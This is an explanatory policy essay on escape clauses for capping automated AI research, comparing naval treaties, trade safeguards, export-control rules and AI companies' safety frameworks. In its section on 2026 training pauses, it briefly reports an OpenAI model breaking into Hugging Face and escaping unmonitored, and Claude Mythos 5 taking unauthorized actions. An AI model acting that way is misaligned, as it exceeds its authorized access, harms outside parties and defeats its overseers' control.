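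Britain and the United States gave formal notice under the clause at the end of March 1938. France said it would not use the clause unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reports that Japanese naval circles threatened to build bigger ships if the others did, although *Yamato* was already under construction. Papers Past's *Naval Expansion* reprints a comment in which The Times of London hoped that the three months of consultation might make the step unnecessary. The consultation did not avert the step, but it led to a new limit.

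On June 30, Britain, France and the United States signed a protocol that raised the maximum to 45,000 tons and kept the 16-inch gun limit. According to Hansard, Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the British navy, told Parliament that the figure was higher than Britain had wanted but the lowest the parties could agree on. Britain said it would stay at 40,000 tons for now and hoped other European navies would do the same. Germany signed a similar protocol that day and the Soviet Union followed in July, according to the Timaru Herald's *Naval Policy* (1938). *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936* (UK Parliament, 1938) shows that Italy joined in December, after the limit had gone up.

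The clause may well have preserved the treaty. Washington had wanted no upper limit, and might have got its way without the duty to consult. The United States began building the Iowa-class battleships in 1940 to a 45,000-ton design with 16-inch guns, so the new ceiling probably had some effect. The members also kept exchanging information about their ships.

One can argue that the protocol only recorded a collapse, because it restrained countries so little. The country that wanted the largest ships effectively set the new limit, and Japan ignored both the old limit and the new one. Germany and Italy were already building battleships several thousand tons heavier than they admitted. Hitler renounced Germany's naval agreement with Britain in April 1939, and war broke out that September, which allowed the warring members to suspend their obligations. The clause therefore preserved restraint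 for a little over a year among countries that still wanted some, but neither it nor any other escape clause could have controlled Japan.

The negotiators had written that none of the naval treaty's provisions should be a precedent, and later arms treaties mostly returned to complete withdrawal. The naval model would still suit a cap on automated AI research better than a supreme-interests clause would. For example, Country A could announce that Country B was using a fifth of its research computing for automated research, raise its own cap from a tenth to a fifth, and keep its inspections and reporting rules. Country A's companies could then match Country B's share but not exceed it.

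### Withdrawal from an AI treaty

Article XV of Scher and colleagues' draft agreement against superintelligence includes the supreme-interests wording but adds conditions that reverse its usual effect. The agreement has no end date, but a state may leave with 12 months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During that year it must cooperate with the other members to certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently inoperable.

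Under the draft, the other members could still take what it calls protective actions against a country that had left, if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. These actions could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes, but the draft treats them as a last resort, normally after steps such as sanctions. The reasoning is that one country's departure could lead others to leave and race. A departing country would lose the hardware it needed for the research, whereas an escape clause in Country A's law would leave companies free to resume it.

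These conditions go further than anything the drafters readily found in past treaties. They would be credible against a small country, but nobody could easily make the United States or China surrender its chips without risking a war. Harsh terms could also lead a government to hide chips before giving notice, or to leave as abruptly as North Korea did in 2003. The drafters suggest alternatives such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chip clusters, hardware that needs several countries' approval to keep working, or placing important infrastructure in third countries. Governments would have to install the technology for all of these while they still trusted each other enough to accept it.

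### What a statute lacks

A government thinking of leaving a treaty has to weigh the loss of its rival's restraint. When the United States left the ABM Treaty, Russia also became free to build national missile defences. Country A would lose no such restraint by lifting its domestic cap, because Country B never accepted one. Since keeping a rival restrained is one of the main reasons for a state to stay in a treaty, the small number of exits that Helfer counted cannot show how rarely governments would use an escape clause in their own law.

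The landmine convention and the 1936 naval treaty are closer to Country A's situation, since the danger in both cases came from a country that had not joined. But their members had made promises to one another. Britain could argue for a lower tonnage limit in 1938 because the United States had agreed to consult it. Country A would have nobody to consult about its own statute unless it adopted the cap jointly with allies and promised to notify them before lifting it.

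A country that stops complying with a treaty that has no exit clause breaks its commitment, but a legislature can repeal its own law whenever it has the votes. Country A's legislature could therefore lift the cap even if the law had no escape clause. Adding one would mean deciding in advance when the cap should end, and possibly letting an official end it without a vote.

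## What do trade safeguards and export controls show?

Trade law and export-control law both let a government drop one of its own commitments because of events abroad, and both set a procedure for establishing that those events have occurred. A trade safeguard lets a country that has promised low tariffs raise them temporarily when a surge of imports seriously injures one of its industries. Under the American foreign-availability rules, the government stops controlling an export when buyers can get an equivalent from another country. These procedures have all five parts of a workable escape clause, while the 1992 nuclear testing law had only two.

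| Part | Trade safeguard | Foreign availability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Rising imports seriously injure a domestic industry | Foreign suppliers offer enough of a comparable item to defeat the control |
| Evidence | Questionnaires, public hearings, industry figures | Sales receipts, catalogues, product samples, intelligence |
| Determination | A trade commission finds injury, then the president chooses the remedy | The commerce secretary makes the finding, which the president can override for a time |
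| Release | A temporary tariff or quota | Exporters no longer need a licence |
| Return to restriction | The tariff or quota ends after four years, or eight at most | Officials can restore the control if the foreign supply ends |

### How a country invokes a safeguard

The modern safeguard comes from American trade politics. A 1934 law let the president negotiate tariff cuts with other countries, and critics worried that industries hurt by the cuts would have no remedy. *Safeguards*, Reynolds's chapter in a history of the US International Trade Commission (USITC), recounts that a 1942 agreement with Mexico let either government withdraw a tariff cut that was seriously injuring its producers. American negotiators used this as their model for Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that set the rules of world trade until the World Trade Organization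 (WTO) took over in 1995.

Article XIX lets a country suspend a tariff promise only "to the extent and for such time as may be necessary" to deal with the injury from a surge in imports. The surge must result from the country's trade commitments and from "unforeseen developments". Japan's trade ministry, METI, notes that the article set no detailed conditions for its use. The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards later added them.

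In the United States, section 201 of the Trade Act of 1974 sets the procedure for safeguards. An investigation begins when representatives of an industry petition the US International Trade Commission, or when the president, the US trade representative or a congressional committee requests one. The commission sends questionnaires, holds hearings and looks for signs of injury such as idle factories, unprofitable firms and unemployment. It normally has 120 days to decide whether imports have seriously injured the industry or threaten to, and 180 days to send the president its report. Only commissioners who found injury may vote on the recommended remedy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safeguards*. The president then decides whether to grant relief and how much.

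The commission must also find that imports are a "substantial cause" of the injury, meaning an important cause and "not less than any other cause". An earlier version of the law, from 1962, required imports to be the major factor in the injury and to result mainly from American tariff cuts. Only 5 of the 29 investigations under that stricter test led to relief. The car industry still failed the looser test in 1980, when three commissioners, a majority, found that the recession had hurt carmakers far more than imports had.

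WTO rules limit every member's safeguards to what is needed to address the injury. Under the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a quota should not normally cut imports below their average over the last three representative years. The International Trade Administration's *Trade Guide* gives a safeguard's normal maximum length as four years, or eight with an extension, and the importing country must gradually loosen the measure during that time. Once it ends, the country must generally wait as long as the measure lasted before protecting the same product again.

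The country must also try to compensate the exporting countries, usually by lowering other tariffs. If the two sides cannot agree, the exporters may retaliate with equivalent barriers. However, they cannot do so during the safeguard's first three years if imports rose in absolute terms and the safeguard otherwise follows the rules.

### The steel tariffs of 2002

In June 2001, after a string of American steelmakers went bankrupt, President George W. Bush's administration asked the USITC to investigate steel imports. That October the commission found injury or a threat of injury in 12 of 33 product groups, split evenly on four and found neither in the rest. In March 2002 Bush announced extra tariffs of 8% to 30%, which were to fall each year and end after three years. He exempted Canada, Mexico and several other countries.

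The European Union and seven other WTO members challenged the tariffs. A WTO panel ruled against the United States in July 2003, and the WTO's Appellate Body upheld most of that ruling in November. The judges reviewed the commission's reasoning rather than deciding for themselves whether the steel industry was in trouble. They faulted the commission for not explaining how unforeseen developments had caused the surge, or how imports of some products could count as rising when they had recently fallen. The commission had also included Canadian and Mexican steel when it found injury, although the tariffs exempted both countries.

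The European Union prepared retaliatory tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, including products from politically important states. On December 4, 2003, Bush ended the steel tariffs, saying they had achieved their purpose. They had been in force for over 20 months and were due to last more than a year longer. WTO rulings apply only to the future, so the exporters received no compensation for the sales they had lost.

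Most other challenges that reached a ruling also succeeded, at least in part, and the Appellate Body never upheld a safeguard. The main exception is a 2021 panel decision that rejected China's case against American tariffs on solar panels. Countries still use safeguards, partly because they can have years of protection before a ruling. Rulings are also less of a threat now, because the Appellate Body has lacked enough members to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can stall a case by appealing. The newest entry in the USITC's *Fact Sheets* on section 201 is from December 2025 and concerns quartz surfaces, such as kitchen worktops.

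### Why an exit needs a price

*The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001) explains why using a safeguard should carry a penalty. In its model, two governments bargain over a penalty for using the escape clause and then set their trade barriers over repeated rounds. In each round, an unexpected shock changes how hard domestic firms lobby for protection. A government under heavy pressure can break its promise for one round, accept the penalty and go back to cooperating. Its partner tolerates this because it may need to use the clause itself later.

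If the penalty for using the exit is too low, governments use it constantly and the agreement achieves little, but if it is too high, a government that suffers a severe shock abandons the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner find that governments settle on a moderate penalty. They also argue that an exit makes an agreement easier to reach in the first place, since neither side is locked into a bargain that may turn out badly.

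Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, show that an escape clause fails when governments can use it without penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government promises to keep a tariff at or below 5% in normal times and 20% in emergencies. Only that government knows how much political pressure it faces. If it wants an 8% tariff, it can declare an emergency, and nobody can show that the emergency is false. Every government will do the same whenever it wants more than 5%, so the agreement works no better than a single 20% limit.

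Bagwell and Staiger examine three ways to discourage governments from using the exit when they don't need it. The first requires a government that declares an emergency to charge a tariff of exactly 20%. A government that wants 8% would then rather stay at 5%, while one that wants 18% would still declare the emergency. The second makes the government pay its trading partner. The third makes it wait before using the exit again, so that it saves the exit for when it needs it most. The WTO has a waiting rule of this kind, and Bagwell and Staiger offer the first formal explanation of why it might help.

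The government of Country A would have private information too. Much of its knowledge of Country B's research would come from secret intelligence, so if it wanted to lift the cap, it could always report that Country B was continuing. Attaching a burden to lifting the cap would make a false report less attractive. Country A has no trading partner to compensate, and the added danger falls partly on its own citizens. It could instead charge companies that exceed the cap a fee to pay for safety research, or make them accept inspectors. The burden would have to be large enough to matter to those companies, but not so large that the legislature repealed the whole cap instead.

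In Rosendorff and Milner's model, the shocks that lead governments to use an escape clause are temporary, so governments can return to cooperation in the next round. A rival, however, keeps the AI capabilities it has gained. A country that uses the clause might therefore accept the penalty once and never restore its AI research restrictions. The penalty would still discourage a government that had little reason to lift its restrictions.

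An escape clause that requires compensation also fails if states can use an easier one instead. In trade, the easier one is antidumping duties, which apply to goods that foreign firms sell abroad for less than at home. They require a lower level of injury than a safeguard does, and the country that imposes them owes no compensation. The WTO's *World Trade Report 2009* gives averages of 205 new antidumping investigations a year and only 12 safeguard investigations. These figures overstate the difference, because a safeguard applies to all suppliers at once, while each exporting country counts as a separate antidumping case.

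Governments have also bypassed the safeguard procedure. The USITC turned down the carmakers in 1980, but the next year Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports. Other governments made similar deals for steel and semiconductors. The 1995 agreement banned such deals, according to the WTO's *Safeguard measures* page. In 2018 President Trump put a 25% tariff on steel under a different American law, which covers threats to national security and requires no finding of serious injury, no time limit and no compensation. A carefully designed escape clause in Country A's cap would do little if another statute let the president waive the cap on security grounds.

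### Do exits lead to bigger promises?

Supporters of an AI escape clause might hope that legislators will accept a stricter cap if they know it can end. Trade offers the best test of that idea because well over a hundred countries have made tariff promises, with different options for getting out of them.

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested whether countries with an exit from their trade commitments promise more. They counted a country as having an exit if it had a national antidumping law, because a country without one cannot easily use antidumping duties, the WTO's most popular exit. Simply comparing countries with and without such a law would mislead, since a country that already plans to join the WTO and cut its tariffs may pass the law for that reason. They therefore modelled the adoption of the law together with the trade commitments, to separate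 the law's effect from the effect of those plans.

After this correction, countries with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join the WTO, accepted lower tariff ceilings and charged lower tariffs in practice. This supports the idea that having a way out of a commitment helps countries make one, although antidumping duties are easy to use and don't require an emergency.

Other studies reviewed in the WTO's report suggest the opposite. Moore and Zanardi followed 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004 and found that those that had used antidumping measures did not later cut tariffs further, and may have cut them less. Feinberg and Reynolds, using data from 24 countries, estimated that there would have been 23% fewer antidumping cases between 1996 and 2003 without the tariff cuts agreed in the previous round of trade talks. Bown and Tovar found that, in India, the products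 with the deepest tariff cuts in the 1990s later received more antidumping and safeguard protection.

These findings can all be true, because having an exit may encourage a country to promise more, and using the exit then takes back some of the promise. The important question is how much of the promise survives, and *How WTO Commitments Tame Uncertainty* (Jakubik and Piermartini, 2019) gives a rough answer from tariff data for 1996 to 2011. It estimates that WTO members would be 4.5 times as likely to raise tariffs if they could do so at will, so the promises still restrain them despite the exits. The WTO considers the statistical evidence on whether exits produce deeper commitments ambiguous.

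An escape clause could likewise help a cap on automated AI research pass while still leaving a real restriction in place. But trading countries have a reason to use their escape clauses sparingly, because they fear losing their partners' tariff cuts, and a country that capped its research alone would have no such reason.

### When foreign sellers end an export control

The American foreign-availability procedure is closer to the case of a rival that will not restrain itself. Since the 1970s, American exporters have argued that a ban on selling a product to a hostile country is pointless if that country can buy the same product elsewhere. Congress wrote this argument into the Export Administration Act of 1979. *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets out the procedure, which is still in the rules of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the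 agency that runs export controls.

The commerce secretary must find that an item meets four criteria:

- The country concerned makes the item itself or can get it from a third country.
- The source is outside American jurisdiction.
- The item is of comparable quality, judged by its function, performance, service life and similar features.
- Enough of it is available to make the American control ineffective.

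For a hostile country, "enough" means the amount that would meet its military needs, so that American sales would not significantly add to its military strength. This applies the marginal-risk argument but requires proof. A foreign firm that has only started work on a similar product, or that could supply only a few, would not satisfy the test.

An exporter can start the process by submitting evidence such as sales receipts, foreign catalogues, photographs or a sample of the product. BIS then gathers its own evidence, including intelligence, and consults the State and Defense Departments. The secretary must decide within four months of the start of an assessment and publish the outcome within five. If a technical advisory committee brings the claim, the limit is 90 days. An assessment that the secretary starts on his or her own initiative has no deadline.

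A finding of foreign availability normally ends the control, but the president can keep it in place for six months on national-security grounds. During that time, the government must negotiate with the foreign suppliers' home countries to stop the sales. The president can extend this period by up to 12 months after certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. If the talks fail, BIS must lift the control. An exporter could wait nearly two years from the start of an assessment for the control to end.

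Under export control law, the burden falls on the side that wants to keep the restriction. To override a finding that would lift it, the president must give reasons, publish an estimate of the economic cost and pursue negotiations, and the override eventually expires. Under safeguard law, the burden falls on the government that wants to escape its commitment. Anyone drafting an AI clause would have to choose which side bears the burden, and that choice would often decide the outcome when the evidence was unclear.

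The procedure also lets the secretary approve a single sale that BIS has refused, for the stated items, country and quantity, without ending the general control. If BIS later learns that the foreign supply is no longer available, the secretary can restore a control that an earlier finding ended.

### Personal computers and encryption

The rules require a published notice for each assessment but not a running total, so individual cases are the best guide to how the procedure worked. In July 1989 Commerce Secretary Robert Mosbacher found that the Soviet bloc could already get personal computers comparable to IBM's PC AT, because firms in Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere were making copies. He ended the export control on such computers. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney objected in public, but President George H. W. Bush did not override the finding.

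IBM had introduced the PC AT almost five years earlier. Its Intel 286 processor was by then two generations old, since Intel had released the 386 in 1985 and the 486 in April 1989. The United States therefore stopped controlling a machine that many manufacturers could copy, and kept controls on the computers that mattered more. Evidence of foreign production was also easy to find, because the makers advertised their products.

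The US government handled encryption software differently. For much of the 1990s it treated strong encryption as a weapon and let companies export only weak versions without a special licence. Software companies pointed to hundreds of foreign encryption products, some as strong as anything American firms could sell. In November 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department's control list. The foreign-availability rules would ordinarily have applied there, but the same order exempted encryption from them. Clinton determined that exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that officials could not discuss the evidence on foreign products in public or in court without revealing secrets.

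The exemption remains in the BIS rules, but the government largely lifted the encryption controls in January 2000 after years of pressure from industry, Congress and privacy campaigners, who had also taken it to court. Foreign competition was one of their main arguments, but it influenced the decision through ordinary politics rather than the procedure written for it.

Two cases cannot prove a pattern, but these suggest that governments follow a rule of this kind for items that are no longer very valuable to them and exempt items they consider vital. Automated AI research would be closer to encryption than to a five-year-old computer. A president could declare the evidence too secret to discuss, either to keep a cap they thought essential or, if they wanted to race, to claim that the trigger had occurred.

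The procedure seems to have fallen out of use. The current text still refers to COCOM, the Cold War committee through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls until they dissolved it in 1994. It also lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, NATO members since 2004, as controlled countries alongside Russia and China. The list of items eligible for the procedure's fast-track licences is empty. Congress repealed most of the 1979 act in 2018.

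### What an AI clause could borrow

Section 201 separates the finding of injury from the decision about what to do. Country A could do the same, so that a finding that Country B has caught up would not automatically end the cap, regardless of who makes each decision. Country A could also borrow the test of causation. Country B might catch up because the cap slowed Country A's companies, because Country B stole their models, or because it built better chips. Lifting the cap would help most in the first case, while better security would address theft more directly.

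The time limits are just as useful. The cap could return by default a year after a release unless officials made a new finding. The duty to negotiate could come before release rather than after it, to give Country B's government a last chance to accept limits.

Measurement is much harder for AI than for steel. An injured industry wants relief, so its firms readily hand over their sales and employment figures, and the commission can subpoena American firms that refuse. The main facts about Country B's automated research are in its laboratories, and its government has strong reasons to hide them. The foreign-availability rules cover foreign conduct, but only for products on sale. Downloadable Chinese models would be easy to assess under the four criteria, but no public listing would include research that Country B's companies never release.

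These procedures are also slow. The steel case took nine months from the administration's request to the announcement of tariffs, and a foreign-availability claim takes four or five months if officials meet their deadlines. A five-month finding would use up about 40% to 80% of the six-to-twelve-month American lead that Amodei estimates. A shorter deadline would leave less time to check the evidence. The slow finding on personal computers did little harm because American manufacturers kept developing faster machines while the export control was in force. A cap on automated AI research, however, would slow development while officials deliberated.

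## How have AI companies used their own escape clauses?

AI companies have written escape clauses for AI restrictions, but no government has. Since 2023, leading developers have published safety policies that promise strong protections for dangerous models, and some of these policies let the company relax those protections if a competitor is careless. The clauses mostly concern safeguards, such as security against theft. However, Anthropic and OpenAI both count the ability to do AI research as a dangerous capability, so their clauses also apply to automated AI research.

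### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI, an AI governance research group, recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company promised to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate safeguards for that level. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that it would probably soon cause a global catastrophe. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and it would make its case in public as far as it could. A rival that merely continued its research would not have met this test.

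The next version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), widened the exception, which had previously required something close to a rogue state. The new clause applied if any other developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that put the world at serious risk. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards on the grounds that it would be adding little to the danger (the marginal-risk argument). In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to regulate.

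Anthropic dropped its promise to pause without ever announcing that this trigger had occurred. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

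Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, defended the rewrite on the forum LessWrong, where some commenters treated it as a broken promise. Max Tegmark, a physicist who leads the group behind the 2023 pause letter, told TechCrunch that Anthropic had abandoned its most important safety commitment. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time he feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

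The timing strengthens the critics' argument. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing that threshold would only have required a written case about the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. The next threshold, dramatically accelerating AI progress, carried much heavier security requirements. Anthropic removed the promise to pause while its models were moving towards that threshold.

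### When Anthropic would now delay

Anthropic's current commitments appear in an appendix about competitors and apply only once the company has, or is about to have, what it calls a highly capable model. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, a model qualifies if Anthropic's models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further. Progress compounds, so if a normal year multiplied the effective scale of AI training by nine, a year at double speed would multiply it by 81.

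| Situation once Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one | Yes, until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Yes, until its protections match or exceed theirs |
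| A competitor is close and lacks a strong safety case, or the evidence is unclear | No, though it may choose to |

If a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

The commitment in the first row has a release condition, because the delay ends when Anthropic loses its lead. The commitment in the second row has an entry condition, and it doesn't apply if even one developer anywhere in the world is careless. The last row covers the situation that most worries supporters of an AI escape clause, in which a rival continues without strong precautions, and Anthropic has made no commitment for that case.

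Uncertainty also makes Anthropic less likely to have to delay. It must delay only if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close or strong evidence that every close competitor is careful, and it acknowledges that in many cases it won't have enough information to know which situation it is in. A release condition that demands proof would instead keep a cap in place when the evidence is unclear. OpenAI is training models of similar strength, so Anthropic could hardly show today that it has no close competitor. An American company would thus excuse Anthropic from delaying, even if every Chinese laboratory were far behind.

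The definition of a highly capable model is also hard to apply, and Anthropic, which makes the final judgement on whether it has been met, has changed it repeatedly. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, it added that the threshold has not been crossed if automation only offsets a slowdown from other causes, so that progress stays steady. A laboratory could therefore automate nearly all its research without triggering the commitments, if its models still could not replace its whole research staff. METR's October estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic is close to the threshold, but the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic measures acceleration against the fastest pace it had sustained over at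 least three generations of models without significant help from AI.

Anthropic can still use the marginal-risk argument, but it must follow a procedure. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, which its chief executive and a designated safety officer normally approve. If the company thinks AI is imposing a high level of risk across the industry, and goes ahead largely because its own share of that risk is small, the report also needs approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are stricter than the 2024 clause's, but Anthropic can avoid them by finding that the risk is low, as it did for its July models.

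### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, in the revised safety rules it announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The rules sort dangerous capabilities into High and Critical levels, in categories that include AI self-improvement. The *Preparedness Framework* allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

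Like the naval escalator clause of 1930, OpenAI's clause loosens restrictions only in the category where the rival acted. But the requirement to stay more protective than the rival is weak. If the rival had no safeguards, almost any safeguards would satisfy it, and the main constraint would be the promise not to raise overall risk, which depends on OpenAI's own assessment. The clause has no provision for restoring safeguards if the rival improves its own.

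OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its internal safety group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other factors, the baseline risk from other companies' models. This review does not require the announcement that the clause does. A critic's LessWrong post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the framework's structure more sensible than before but objected that it sets no level of assurance for safeguards, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". If the required standard is vague, a company has little need for a formal exception to it.

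The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends some protections for the industry collectively and states that the company's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organizations adopt similar ones. Because this condition applies before adoption, it is closer to an entry condition than to an escape clause. It involves no formal finding about anyone's conduct.

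OpenAI does not appear to have announced any adjustment under its clause. The one clear test came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* identified the Astra model as the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards. The company had already decided to replace the framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company thought the rules, most of which date from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building.

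### Pauses that had nothing to do with rivals

Both companies held back some of their work in 2026 without waiting for a competitor to do the same. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited the evidence about Astra and the July incident in which an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin adds that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. OpenAI also began to require monitoring of its most capable models during part of their training, which takes about 20% more computing. It had not monitored the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

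Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions. The staff Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), which also observed that neither company was stopping.

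Anthropic decided in November to postpone its next model, although no incident had preceded the decision. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay will continue beyond January if the company is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

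Anthropic also announced a limit on automated AI research. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on improving later ones, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period about four to six times as long on everyone. Anthropic calls its own 14-day wait experimental and can drop it at any time.

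These decisions complicate the argument Anthropic made in February. The company had refused to promise a pause because careless rivals would benefit, yet it paused twice within ten months while its rivals kept working. The difference is probably length, since a delay of a few weeks does a leading company little harm, whereas the promise it dropped could have stopped development for as long as the safeguards took to build. Investors did not react badly to the November delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, although rumours of a code-breaking breakthrough that weekend may explain the rise.

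Amodei also thinks one company's restraint can spread. In his November essay, he describes a "Race to the Top", in which candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice tell the companies they turned down, and those companies become more interested in the practice. If this works, a careful company's choices affect more than its own small share of the risk, which weakens the marginal-risk argument somewhat. Amodei says the effect is stronger for a company in the lead, which is also a reason to stay there. Mowshowitz objects that a company leading this race also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and he thinks even the best safety standard in the race is still far too low. The pauses of August and September do not show whether restraint spreads, because each company had just had incidents of its own.

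### Rewriting instead of invoking

The formal clauses seem to have gone unused partly because the companies had easier ways to loosen their promises. Countries make a similar choice when they restrict imports through antidumping duties rather than safeguards. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In 2024 it missed a deadline for testing its models by three days, and the next version lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. In May 2025, eight days before it first applied its third level of security to a model, it excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the threats that level had to withstand.

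Anthropic gave a reason each time it loosened a rule. It said that a three-month cycle led to rushed tests, and that the dangers at the third level did not depend much on insider theft. Other revisions added obligations, such as the regular risk reports introduced in version 3.0 and a later provision that let the trust demand an outside review of them. Loosening is also legitimate if the original rule was badly designed, and nobody had experience with such rules in 2023. But none of these changes required Anthropic to show that a rival had done anything.

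Anthropic's procedure for changing its policy makes it easy to rewrite. The chief executive and the safety officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trust. Anthropic has to publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. By contrast, the United States had to give Russia six months' notice before leaving the ABM Treaty.

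The law now limits this freedom slightly. GovAI notes that company frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Developers may change a framework if they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days. Both companies also keep their legal commitments in separate documents. OpenAI (2026) published one in May that covers the California law and the EU's code of practice, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for its safety work. A company can revise its voluntary promises without necessarily changing its legal commitments.

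Companies are an imperfect guide to what states would do. A company that pauses alone can lose customers to domestic competitors, while Country A's cap would bind all its companies at once, leaving only foreign rivals as a concern. A company also judges its own compliance, and its board can amend its policy in private. Country A's legislature would have to amend the law by public vote, under scrutiny from courts and opposition parties. Because changing a law is harder, officials in Country A would probably rely on an escape clause more than the companies did, and its exact wording would matter more.

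## Does an escape clause put the least cautious state in charge?

A country restricts automated AI research because it thinks the research is dangerous, and the danger remains when another country does the same work. If the restriction ends because a rival went ahead, the less cautious government has set the standard for both countries. It can do this without negotiating, offering anything, or knowing about the clause.

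If countries' escape clauses referred to one another, one country could end the restrictions in all of them. Suppose five countries each cap automated research, and each law lifts its cap if any of the other four exceeds the limit. Once the least cautious country exceeds the limit, the other four caps lapse as well.

### The arithmetic of several rivals

Suppose Country A's law names five rivals, and each has a 10% chance per year of triggering the clause, independently of the others. The cap stays in force for a year only if none of the five triggers the clause, which has a probability of 0.9^5, or about 59%. The probability that the cap lasts three years is 0.9^15, or about 21%. If the law names only one rival, that probability is 0.9^3, or about 73%.

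The least cautious rival has the most effect on how long the cap lasts. If four of the five rivals each have a 2% chance per year of triggering the clause and the fifth has a 40% chance, the cap has about a 17% chance of lasting three years. Cutting the four careful countries' chances to zero would raise that only to 22%, whereas halving the fifth's yearly chance would raise it to 40%.

Treating the rivals' chances of crossing the line as independent is pessimistic, because one leaked model or published method could take several over together. If all five always crossed together, the cap would be as likely to last as with a single rival. Drafters could also require two of the five to cross before the cap ends. With independent 10% annual chances, that raises the chance of the cap lasting three years from 21% to 59%, but one rival could then pull far ahead while the cap stayed in place.

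The trigger matters more than the number of rivals. A clause that lifts the cap if China merely continues its research would lift it at once, since China's advisers say development will go on. They said so at the Hong Kong forum, where, Faisal reported, the panellists agreed that the industry is already dealing with AI that helps build its own successors.

A trigger based on catching up would give Country A some time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers and assumes that a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. The follower slows down because it learns from the leader's work and has less to learn as the gap closes. Under the model's other assumptions, this learning accounts for 81% of the follower's progress at the start. Nobody has measured the real share, but if it is large, a rival would take longer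 to trigger the clause than its present lag suggests.

### Macon's Bill No. 2

A rival can also manipulate a clause without changing its conduct. Napoleon did this to the United States in 1810.

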